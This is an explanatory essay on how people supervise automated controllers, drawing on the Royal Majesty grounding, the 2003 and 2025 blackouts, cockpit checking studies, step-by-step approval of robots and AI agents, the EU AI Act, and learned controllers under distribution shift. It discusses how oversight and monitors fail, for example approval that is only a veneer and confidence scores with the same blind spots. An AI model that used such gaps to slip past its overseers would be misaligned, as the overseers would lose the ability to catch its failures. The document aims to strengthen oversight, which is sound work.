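Suppose 100 cubic metres an hour flow into a vessel, nothing flows out, and there is room for another 30 cubic metres. The vessel will be full in 18 minutes, whatever the valve indicator shows. A computer can do this calculation continuously and show the result as one number on an overview screen, which is much easier for operators than doing it themselves during a flood of alarms.

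The outflow has to be measured by a meter. If the computer estimates it from the indicated position of the valve, a wrong indication will also make the balance look right. Even if each meter is accurate to 2 percent, the difference between two flows of 100 cubic metres an hour is uncertain by about 3 cubic metres an hour. The balance would show a shut valve almost at once but could take a long time to show a small leak.

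An accurate valve indication might not have prevented the explosion. The HSE criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed. But operators would have had a much clearer reason to stop if they had known that a vessel was filling and the liquid had nowhere to go.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable.

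The cable between the antenna and the ship's GPS receiver failed about an hour after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the officers' console. The installer had not connected the receiver's output for a louder alarm.

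The autopilot had an alarm for this sort of problem. The autopilot estimated the position by dead reckoning, and the alarm sounded if the receiver's position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. The comparison worked well while the receiver had satellites. Once the receiver lost them, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so both had the same errors and the alarm stayed silent for about 33 hours.

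The crew had learned to trust the alarm on earlier voyages. The GPS signal had often broken up for a few minutes, which made the reported position jump and usually set off the alarm, so the officers reasonably expected bad GPS data to come with a loud noise. This time the reported position changed smoothly, without the sudden jump that had triggered the alarm before.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marker, because the manufacturer expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to leave the position blank. Each company had assumed that the other interpreted an industry standard the same way it did. Unplugging the antenna in harbour and waiting for an alarm would have exposed the mismatch in minutes. The NTSB recommended a more systematic check, in which engineers work through each way a part could fail and trace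 what the rest of the system would do.

The officers also made checks that could not have failed. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the figures from the same receiver, so the chart agreed with the screen. Early that evening the chief officer saw an echo on the radar where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been. It was probably a different buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The two looked alike on radar, and although their lights flashed in different patterns, glare from the setting sun kept the officer from identifying the buoy by eye. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the master it had been sighted, later explaining that the GPS showed the ship on track.

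Better evidence was available from the ship's Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified to comparing the two receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship had drifted steadily, it would already have been about 14 miles off course. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm would also have warned them, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual 3 metres.

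The NTSB recommended that such systems compare independent position receivers and sound an alarm when they differ. The ship drifted about half a mile an hour on average, so an alarm set at two miles would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the ship reached the shoal. That limit would also have allowed for the difference of up to a mile that the officers expected near Bermuda even when both receivers were working. It is 18 times looser than the limit on the real alarm, which failed, but it would have worked because the alarm would have compared different sources.

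A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would also have revealed the loose cable. It would not protect a ship against jammed or faked satellite signals, which would affect both receivers. A radar range to a known headland or a depth reading would still give a warning, because neither depends on satellites.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported cost estimates of $6 billion or more. The Register (2004) reported that one direct cause was the "silent failure" of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company.

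The alarm software stopped working at 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, but operators depended on alarms to tell them which of its many screens to look at. At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and shut down. A second followed at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, each pushing more power onto the remaining lines. When another major line failed at 16:05:57, the collapse became difficult or impossible to stop. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the body that wrote the grid's operating rules, found that the operators did not begin to suspect their alarms until more than 90 minutes after the software failed.

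When the alarm is working, silence is very good evidence that a command succeeded. In the earlier example, only about 1 command in a million fails without setting off the alarm. If the alarm isn't working, silence is no evidence of success, and the chance of failure is still 1 in 10,000.

The length of the silence might have alerted the operators. NERC notes that they would normally have received scores of routine alarms in that time. If 60 alarms usually arrived at random over 90 minutes, the chance of a given 15-minute period passing without one would be about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common, but an hour without any should still have seemed strange. People find it much harder to notice that something has stopped than that something has started, so a machine is better suited to watching for missing alarms.

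A heartbeat is a signal that a working system sends at regular intervals, so that its absence reveals a failure. If the alarm software had sent one every minute to a separate computer, that computer could have warned the operators by about 14:16. But a heartbeat that showed only that the alarm program was running could have been as misleading as the check that support staff made after two of FirstEnergy's servers failed. They restarted the first server, found all its programs running, and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still stuck.

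A better check would test the whole chain. Every few minutes, the system could simulate a harmless event, such as a change in an imaginary circuit breaker, and check that the alarm appeared on the operators' screens. With a test every ten minutes, the operators would have known of the failure by 14:24, about 40 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The same test after the restart would have revealed the problem at about 15:08, according to NERC. One line was out by then, but almost an hour remained to act.

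Old data can mislead supervisors just as silent alarms can. When the servers failed, paper charts in the control room kept moving while their pens drew the last valid value as a straight line. The regional coordinator responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid was watching for overloads with a tool that did not receive line failures as they happened. NERC found that with up-to-date information, the coordinator could have warned FirstEnergy of a dangerous overload risk as early as 15:10. Displays should therefore show when each reading was measured and grey out readings that are too old. Showing when the screen last refreshed is not enough, because a screen can refresh every second and still show an hour-old reading.

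FirstEnergy's operators did receive independent evidence. At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly shut down at its end. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. An outside report of an event that the screen doesn't show is a reason to check whether the screen is right, which here would have meant looking up the state of one circuit breaker.

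The blackout might have happened even with working alarms. NERC also blamed FirstEnergy for letting trees grow too close to its lines, and found that the company had no adequate way to cut customers' demand quickly. NERC's analysis suggests that disconnecting 2,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron after the third line failed could have stopped the collapse in that area. If operators had known that the first line failed at 15:05, they would have had time to try this or something milder, but without alarms they did not know they had a decision to make.

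### Why commands are worth showing too

Displays should show commands as well as results, even though displays of commands have caused so much trouble. A supervisor needs both to see when they disagree. The command shows how large a correction a controller is making to keep conditions normal, as the control wheel did on China Airlines 006. It can also reveal what action the controller is attempting before the process has responded.

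Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested this last advantage at the University of Michigan. Ten volunteers watched a cursor and three moving targets on a screen and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A hidden operator steered the cursor with a sliding handle. The further the operator moved the handle, the faster the cursor went, so the handle's position was the command and the cursor's position was the result.

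Seeing the command as well as the cursor should help an observer work out where the cursor is being sent. If the operator moves the handle in proportion to the gap between target and cursor, then *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *u* is the command, *r* the target's position, *y* the cursor's position and *K* a constant. The observer can then calculate the target's position as *r* = *y* + *u*/*K*, whereas someone who sees only the cursor has to assume that it is already close to its target. In a simulation that included a human-like reaction delay, using the command reduced the typical error in estimating the target's position by about 30 percent.

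The volunteers did the task in three ways. In one they had only the screen. In another they could also see a second handle that moved with the operator's. In the third they rested a hand on that second handle and felt it move.

| What the volunteer had | Correct target, share of the time | Average delay after a change of target |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Screen and sight of the handle | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
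| Screen and feel of the handle | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

Volunteers did best when they felt the command through the handle, but the only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between feeling the handle and seeing it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore did not establish that feeling the command is better than having no command display. The comparison with no display may be slightly unfair to the handle, because the operator happened to steer less accurately in the trials where volunteers could see or feel it, which made the target harder to identify. Some volunteers said that watching the handle distracted them or that they ignored it, which is plausible because they needed their eyes for the screen, while their hands were free.

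The study was small and used a person in place of the automation. It tested whether people can recognise a controller's aim. Recognising the aim would have helped on the ferry Aratere, where the autopilot began a turn of 34° instead of 3°. Nothing broke during the study, so it did not test whether people can tell that a command has failed. A handle that moves with the command would feel normal even if the cursor had stopped responding.

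On Boeing aircraft the autothrottle moves the thrust levers, so pilots can see and feel what it is doing. On most Airbus aircraft the levers stay still while the automatic system changes the thrust, so pilots have to read the engine instruments. Judging by the Michigan experiment, moving levers seem better, but only for pilots who have a hand on them. They did not alert the crew of Sriwijaya 182. A moving control can make a command easier to perceive, but it still needs an alarm for when nobody is holding it.

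## Which checks should people make, and which should be automatic?

A display that shows commands beside results is useful only if someone or something compares the two. Since the early 1980s, researchers have disagreed about how much of the comparing people should do, because automation tends to leave people with the kind of checking they do worst.

### The dispute over the human monitor

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that process plant designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But Mackworth had found that people's attention to a display fades if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people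 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's more serious objection is that an operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, because plants install computers to decide faster than people and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate, that same judgement is a poor test of the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Taking over is also difficult, since manual skills fade and an operator who has only been watching lacks a feel for the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

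This objection applies to judging a controller's decisions more than to confirming their effects. A supervisor may not know whether 34 percent is the right opening for a valve, but can still see whether the tank is filling. A ship's officer can see that the ship is not turning without repeating the autopilot's calculations. However, the limits on attention apply to both judging decisions and confirming effects.

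In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) accepted that people were losing touch with the processes they supervised, but he blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. He imagined a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates silently, as it did on China Airlines Flight 006. A first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

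Norman supported this with a pilot's report of a fuel leak. The autopilot had been turning the control wheel to balance the aircraft, and nobody had noticed. Then the second officer, whose job included managing the fuel, mentioned that the level in one tank was falling when it should not have been. The captain sent him to look at the wing, noticed the turned wheel, and had the autopilot switched off, which confirmed the imbalance. The second officer did not know what was wrong, but his observation was enough to start the search.

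Another of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the captain had probably become incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. The captain was president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

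These cases show that a human controller can be as silent as an autopilot and that the silence is dangerous either way, which weakens the thought experiment. Norman conceded that the crews had the necessary information in all his cases, and that nobody yet knew how to make a machine comment on its work as naturally as a good colleague does. He gave separate alarms with fixed thresholds as an example of what not to do. Better feedback is therefore a sound aim, but it does not solve Bainbridge's problem of getting people to pay attention to it.

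Norman later came closer to her position. Writing about automated cars, he argued that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because supervisors learn to rely on it over hundreds or thousands of hours. He rejected the rule that a trained driver must sit ready to take over.

Another response is to remove people from loops that are too fast for them, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build a process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down themselves. When they have less time than that but more than a few seconds, they can use responses they have practised until these are almost automatic.

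Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give fuel injector pumps as an example of equipment that works too quickly for human oversight. They add the condition that engineers must define in advance every relevant situation in which the limits on the machine have to hold. Removing the person from the loop therefore moves the human work to design and testing, and a fast response will not help if the designers have prepared for the wrong emergency.

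The three arguments are compatible. Machines should watch for rare events, make the fastest responses, and report unusual effort before they reach the limits of their range. People can investigate what the machines report and check in advance that the automatic responses will work.

### Callouts, repeat-backs and second looks

Many airlines require pilots to read each new mode aloud from the annunciator and then watch the altitude, speed and heading to see whether the aircraft follows it.

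Supervisors also need to notice when an expected change does not happen. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024) compares this with supervising a coffee machine overnight. A sensible supervisor would learn the order of its steps and set an alarm to ring just before each change. Barshi's aviation example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983 after it flew off course. The pilots probably did not realise that the autopilot was still holding a heading and had never switched to following the planned route. Checking the autopilot when the switch was due would have been much easier than watching it continuously.

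Nuclear operators use a repeat-back for spoken instructions. One person gives the instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is right. This catches a misheard valve number before anyone turns the valve, but it does not show that the valve moved. *Check Mate*, a review of human checking (Watson and Sides, 2018), quotes several further checks defined in the US Department of Energy's handbook DOE-HDBK-1028. The table applies them to a worker who has to open a valve.

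| Check | What people do | What it is best at catching |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | The worker thinks through the action and its expected result, acts, then verifies the result | A lapse of attention |
| Peer-checking | A colleague agrees with the worker on the valve and the action beforehand | The wrong valve, before anyone touches it |
| Concurrent verification | Two people on the spot separately confirm the valve's condition before, during and after the action | An error that would do harm at once |
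| Independent verification | Someone else confirms the valve's condition at another time, away from the worker | An error that can still be corrected later |

Independent verification is a good choice after maintenance on a backup pump, which the plant may not need for weeks, but a poor one if opening the wrong valve releases toxic gas immediately.

A second person who reads the same instrument also doesn't provide independent evidence. At Three Mile Island, any number of people could have looked at the relief valve's light and agreed that it was off. Watson and Sides recommend that an independent checker use different sources of information. For a valve, the second person could read the flow instead of the position indicator, because having a second indication matters more than having another person sign off.

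### How often people catch errors

The best numbers on checking in ordinary work come from *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010). Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 normal flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 a flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18 percent of them.

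| Departure from procedure | Number seen | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between crew and air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Settings on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Aircraft systems set up wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Late or omitted callouts | 211 | 12 |
| Checklist used to set switches instead of to check them | 48 | 1 |
| Omitted verifications | 113 | 1 |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews caught the departures from procedure whose consequences were easiest to see. An air traffic controller may question a wrong reply, but a skipped verification usually has no noticeable effect. Misuse of checklists is similarly hard to notice. Pilots were supposed to set the switches from memory and then use the list to confirm them. Those who used the list to set the switches still completed every item, but they didn't check the switches a second time.

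Most of these departures from procedure did no apparent harm. The researchers analysed the consequences for roughly half of the flights. On those flights, 89 percent of the departures had no visible effect beyond slightly weaker safeguards, but 9 percent led to an undesired state, such as a wrong airspeed. Crews also had many opportunities for error and probably departed from procedure on fewer than 1 percent of them. The low rate of detection is worrying mainly because the same checks have to work on the rare flight where something important is wrong.

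The 18 percent is not a general rate for human checking, since similar observations by other researchers found that crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study found 63 percent. Dismukes and Berman counted trivial departures that other observers may have ignored. They also had only one observer on each flight, who had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. But these problems could hardly explain the difference between 25 out of 33 and 1 out of 113.

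Detection also varied with rank. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 percent. Some first officers may have noticed a problem but hesitated to challenge a senior colleague, as on Cape Cod.

Several checks can also miss the same error. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressure control in manual mode. They missed the setting during their preflight procedures, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after take-off. They then apparently mistook the cabin altitude warning for another warning and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. All 121 people aboard died. If each check had independently missed one error in ten, all three would have missed only one in a thousand. But the same two people made all three checks, probably expecting the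 switch to be in its usual position.

Adding a checker can make people less careful. Suppose a worker sets 1 valve in 100 wrongly and a checker catches 9 in 10 of those errors, leaving 1 valve in 1,000 wrong. If the worker relies on the checker and makes twice as many errors, while the checker trusts the worker and catches only half of them, 1 valve in 100 is left wrong, the same as with no checker. Watson and Sides found signs of this at a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become routine and staff assumed somebody else would spot any errors. They also found little evidence from any industry on how well such checks work.

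A sensor can reliably detect whether a switch is in its required position, so a machine should usually make that check. Electronic checklists on some aircraft already do this. People are more useful when the right answer depends on the situation, or when two instruments disagree and someone has to work out why. When a person does have to check a simple setting, the procedure should ask for the value on the instrument, since someone can answer "checked" without looking.

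### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. It was the European grid's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage. An expert panel investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), shows how little time the operators had before the supply failed.

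| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant variations in voltage |
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 megawatts of generation around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 megawatts around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 megawatts across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

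Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage rose further and made other generators disconnect. The time from the first disconnection to the loss of synchronism was 22 seconds. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and coordinated a response across two countries in that time.

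Spain relied partly on conventional power stations to absorb reactive power, but some of them did not absorb as much as they should have. The rules required a generator's output of reactive power to match its reference value at least 75 percent of the time. A generator could miss this target for six hours a day and still comply, but some missed it for longer. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to react to a change in voltage, and imposed no financial penalty for missing the target. Power Magazine reports that some stations seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings instead of the full range the grid rules called for.

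Many wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage, because they kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar plant absorbs 10 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts it produces. If it cuts production from 500 megawatts to 300, it absorbs 30 units instead of 50, even if the voltage is already too high. The controller is then working as designed, although the plant should be absorbing more reactive power to bring the voltage down.

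The operators also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them manually. They had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations on the grid lowered the voltage. By 12:32 they had about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity connected and did not have time to add the rest. This is a strong case for automatic switching, although an automatic system would have to avoid repeatedly switching the reactors on and off during oscillations.

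Automation alone was not enough. The grid's emergency system automatically cut off customers, as designed, but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand helps when there is too little generation, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Many generators' automatic protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Manheim and Homewood's condition applies here because engineers had prepared a fast response to a different emergency.

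Much of this could have been confirmed before 12:32. Engineers could have inspected protection settings and tested generators' response to voltage on any ordinary day. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how the reactive power generators supplied differed from what the grid required. Suppose they had asked ten generators to absorb 100 units each, and a screen had shown at 11:00 that 300 of the 1,000 units were not being absorbed. They would have had an hour and a half to telephone the power stations, bring another generator into service or keep more reactors in reserve.

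This might not have prevented the blackout, because the panel found several interacting causes, including the small margin between Spain's normal voltage limit and the level at which generators disconnected. But according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the final report identified ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon, so the missing support seems to have mattered a great deal. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that even afterwards, the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several distribution and generating companies.

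*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. The distinction also suits the grid well. People could not have supervised the last 22 seconds but could have supervised generator performance over the preceding months.

### Waiting for approval at each step

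If a process can safely stop, the machine can wait for a person to validate each step before starting the next. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, built a robot that works this way for places such as nuclear facilities, where people cannot safely go. It tightens a bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes:

1. The robot moves near the bolt.
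2. A vision system locates the bolt. In the trials, the researchers simulated this system.
3. The robot fits its socket over the bolt.
4. It tightens the bolt until the measured torque, or twisting force, reaches the target.
5. It turns back slightly to release the socket.
6. It moves away.

After each step, the operator looks at the camera image and instrument readings, then decides whether to continue, repeat the step or take manual control. This keeps an error in locating the bolt from automatically becoming an error in tightening it.

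In one experiment, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was wrong by about 4 centimetres and had the operator approve it to simulate a missed check. The operator saw the error on camera while the robot was moving, stopped it and completed the coupling by hand. An operator can therefore recover from a missed check, but the trial does not measure how often operators would miss one, because the researchers arranged the mistake.

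The robot limited excessive force automatically, without operator approval. With a controller that let the arm yield on contact, the peak force in misaligned trials fell from about 163 newtons to 50. A rigid controller triggered the safety stop in all 20 of its trials, while the yielding one never triggered it. The operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take manual control, far too long to prevent damage from a collision. In 20 tightening trials under manual control, a single experienced operator succeeded 19 times. In the other trial, the robot's arm collided with itself. The operator had not noticed the problem, even though the screen showed the arm's full position.

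An operator's approval is also only as reliable as the evidence it is based on. Pagliara and colleagues note that the operator could approve a step based on torque and a camera image even though the joint did not meet the facility's requirements. A damaged thread can resist turning and produce the right torque without clamping the pipes properly. A leak test would check whether the joint seals, which is what the facility wants, but the researchers did not perform one.

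Asking for approval takes time, but so does redoing work when an error is found late. Suppose a machine performs 20 steps of one minute each and gets 1 step in 50 wrong, and each approval takes a person 15 seconds. When the person finds an error, the machine repeats everything from the wrong step onwards.

| When the person checks | Time spent checking | Average time redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
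| After every step | 5 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| After every fifth step | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Only at the end | 0.25 minutes | about 4 minutes | more than 4 minutes |

If *c* is the time for one check, *p* the chance that a step goes wrong and *t* the time a step takes, the best number of steps between checks is roughly:

*k* = √(2*c* / *pt*)

In this case, the result is five. Checks should be more frequent when errors are common or steps are slow, and less frequent when each check takes longer.

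Jieyu Zhou and colleagues developed a model of this kind for AI agents in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes. Checking at intermediate points chosen by the model took about 13.5 percent less time than checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. This is reasonable evidence that checking only at the end wastes time, but saving time is a different goal from preventing serious harm.

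The formula also assumes that people catch every error and that the machine can redo every step. In the example, 49 of every 50 steps are correct, so someone who approves each one will soon expect the next to be correct too. And extra time cannot undo the release of a gas or the deletion of a record that has no backup. The machine should always request approval before steps like these, however rarely they go wrong, and request it less often for steps that are easy to reverse. Each request should include fresh evidence, such as a measured position, because an "approve" button alone gives the person nothing to check.

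### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

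These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in electricity supply, and the later one is for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Act also does not cover controllers that only follow rules written by people, such as an ordinary pressure regulator or ship's autopilot.

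Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not expressly require evidence from outside the system they oversee. A company might therefore provide a stop button, a trained person and a screen that shows only the commands the system has sent. That person could not tell when to press the button. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves a predetermined decision gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking companies to demonstrate what the overseer would see when a command fails.

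Guidance for industrial plants is more specific. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise plants to keep people involved in important decisions, provide ways to fall back safely if the AI fails, and avoid using large language models for safety decisions. This voluntary guidance fits the evidence on fast failures better than a general demand for human oversight does, because the agencies also call for protection that does not depend on the AI.

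### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails. The person shields the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

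In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone.

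The Board named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk management and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, so some personal blame seems fair. But Uber had given one person a long monitoring task of the kind Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier, and had withheld the one warning that might have made her look up. The company could have corrected both problems on any day before the crash, while Vasquez had only a few seconds to act. The case against the operator is weaker when no independent evidence is available, as with the Air Force relief valve. That operator could not have learned from the panel that the valve was shut,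 but the people who wired and approved the light could have found the flaw by testing it with the valve jammed.

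## What changes when the controller was learned from data?

The autopilots, regulators and interlocks in these accidents mostly followed rules that somebody had written down. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or by trial and error. Its supervisor can still use position switches, flow meters and disagreement alarms, because a jammed valve gives the same readings whatever sent the command. But the supervisor will find it harder to tell whether the controller itself is behaving normally, because nobody has written down what normal behaviour would be.

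### From measurements to actions

The trained part of such a controller is called its policy, a calculation that takes measurements and produces an action. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually simple one. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The plasma in EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, is stretched vertically, and once it starts to drift up or down, it drifts faster and faster unless a coil pushes it back. The policy takes the plasma's vertical position and produces a number between −1 and 1. Multiplying this number by 180 gives the coil's voltage, so an output of 0.5 means 90 volts.

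Nobody programmed the link between height and voltage. The policy tried voltages in a simulated copy of the machine, and after each step it earned a reward equal to the distance by which the plasma had moved closer to its target:

*reward* = |*Z*(before)| − |*Z*(after)|

Here *Z* is the plasma's distance above or below the target. Moving from 12 millimetres off target to 9 gives a reward of 3 millimetres, and moving from 9 to 12 gives a penalty of the same size. Over 100,000 steps, the training program adjusted the policy to make highly rewarded voltages more likely.

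The machine's conventional controller calculates its voltage from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number. An engineer can check the result with a calculator. The learned policy is a neural network with four layers of 256 units, or about 200,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself. With height as the only input, engineers could still plot the voltage for every height. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to start up a simulated plasma. That policy takes dozens of measurements and targets and adjusts nine coil settings and a gas supply every millisecond, so engineers could not plot its behavior in the same way.

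### What the supervisor loses

At start-up the plasma rests against the tokamak's inner wall, and magnetic fields later pull it away. Conventional systems switch control rules at this point, and a display can show which rules are in use. The policy that Adishchev and colleagues trained handles both phases and determines when to move between them. It has no mode label, so its supervisor cannot misread one, as the Asiana pilots could, or use one to check what the controller is doing.

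The supervisor also has no written rule to compare the controller's behaviour with. Around the time the plasma left the wall, this policy stretched it much faster than the targets called for. Adishchev and colleagues think this makes the transition smoother and more stable. They also gave the policy extra reward for getting the plasma clear of the wall, which made a temporary error in shape worthwhile. In a conventional controller, such a departure from the targets would suggest a fault. A supervisor would need to know how the designers had set up this policy's training to guess that it might not be one here.

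The hardest thing to replace is a known range of conditions in which the controller works. Adishchev and colleagues trained their policy on target currents from 200 to 350 kiloamperes, then tested it on 1,024 combinations of targets within the training ranges. It pulled the plasma clear of the wall in 86 percent of the tests and kept it clear to the end in 58 percent. For targets above 300 kiloamperes, it kept the plasma clear to the end in only 28 percent. Some of those targets may be physically unreachable, so the policy isn't necessarily to blame, but it clearly didn't work across the whole range it was trained on.

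Testing can recover some of this knowledge. Tests on a simulated machine gave a rough rule for which targets were likely to succeed. At 330 kiloamperes, for example, the plasma's minor radius (half its width) had to be more than about 30 centimetres. A supervisor could use such a rule as an operating limit, but only for the simulated machine.

### When conditions leave the training data

Distribution shift occurs when a controller's inputs move outside the conditions it was trained on. Suppose a learned controller for the water tank was trained while customers drew between 30 and 70 litres a minute. It never needed to supply more than 75, so its output levels off there. One hot day, customers draw 90. The controller holds the valve at 75 percent, and the tank loses 15 litres a minute. The level falls so slowly that the gauge shows no change for 13 minutes.

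The controller gives no sign of trouble because a neural network produces an answer for any input. It applies the same smooth functions whether or not training included anything similar, so a small change in the measurements usually causes a small change in the action. Smooth action therefore shows that the calculation is running but does not show whether the action is right. A conventional controller that adds up past errors would have kept opening the valve. In simulation, Xing and colleagues added a sum of past errors outside their policy to correct the small errors that remained when the real machine differed from the training model.

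An alarm that sounds when a measurement leaves its training range would catch the draw of 90 litres but miss an unusual combination of ordinary readings. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) monitor a simulated chemical plant by comparing 42 readings at once with 3,040 samples of normal running. One score rises when readings are unusually far from average, and another rises when they stop varying together in the usual way. In one trial, when a pressure sensor began to read low, the second score revealed the fault within a minute, while the first reacted strongly only much later.

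Such a monitor shows that conditions are unfamiliar, but not whether the controller can cope with them. The controller's own confidence is a poor guide too. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen, and that its confidence is not independent evidence because it has the same blind spots as the model's decisions.

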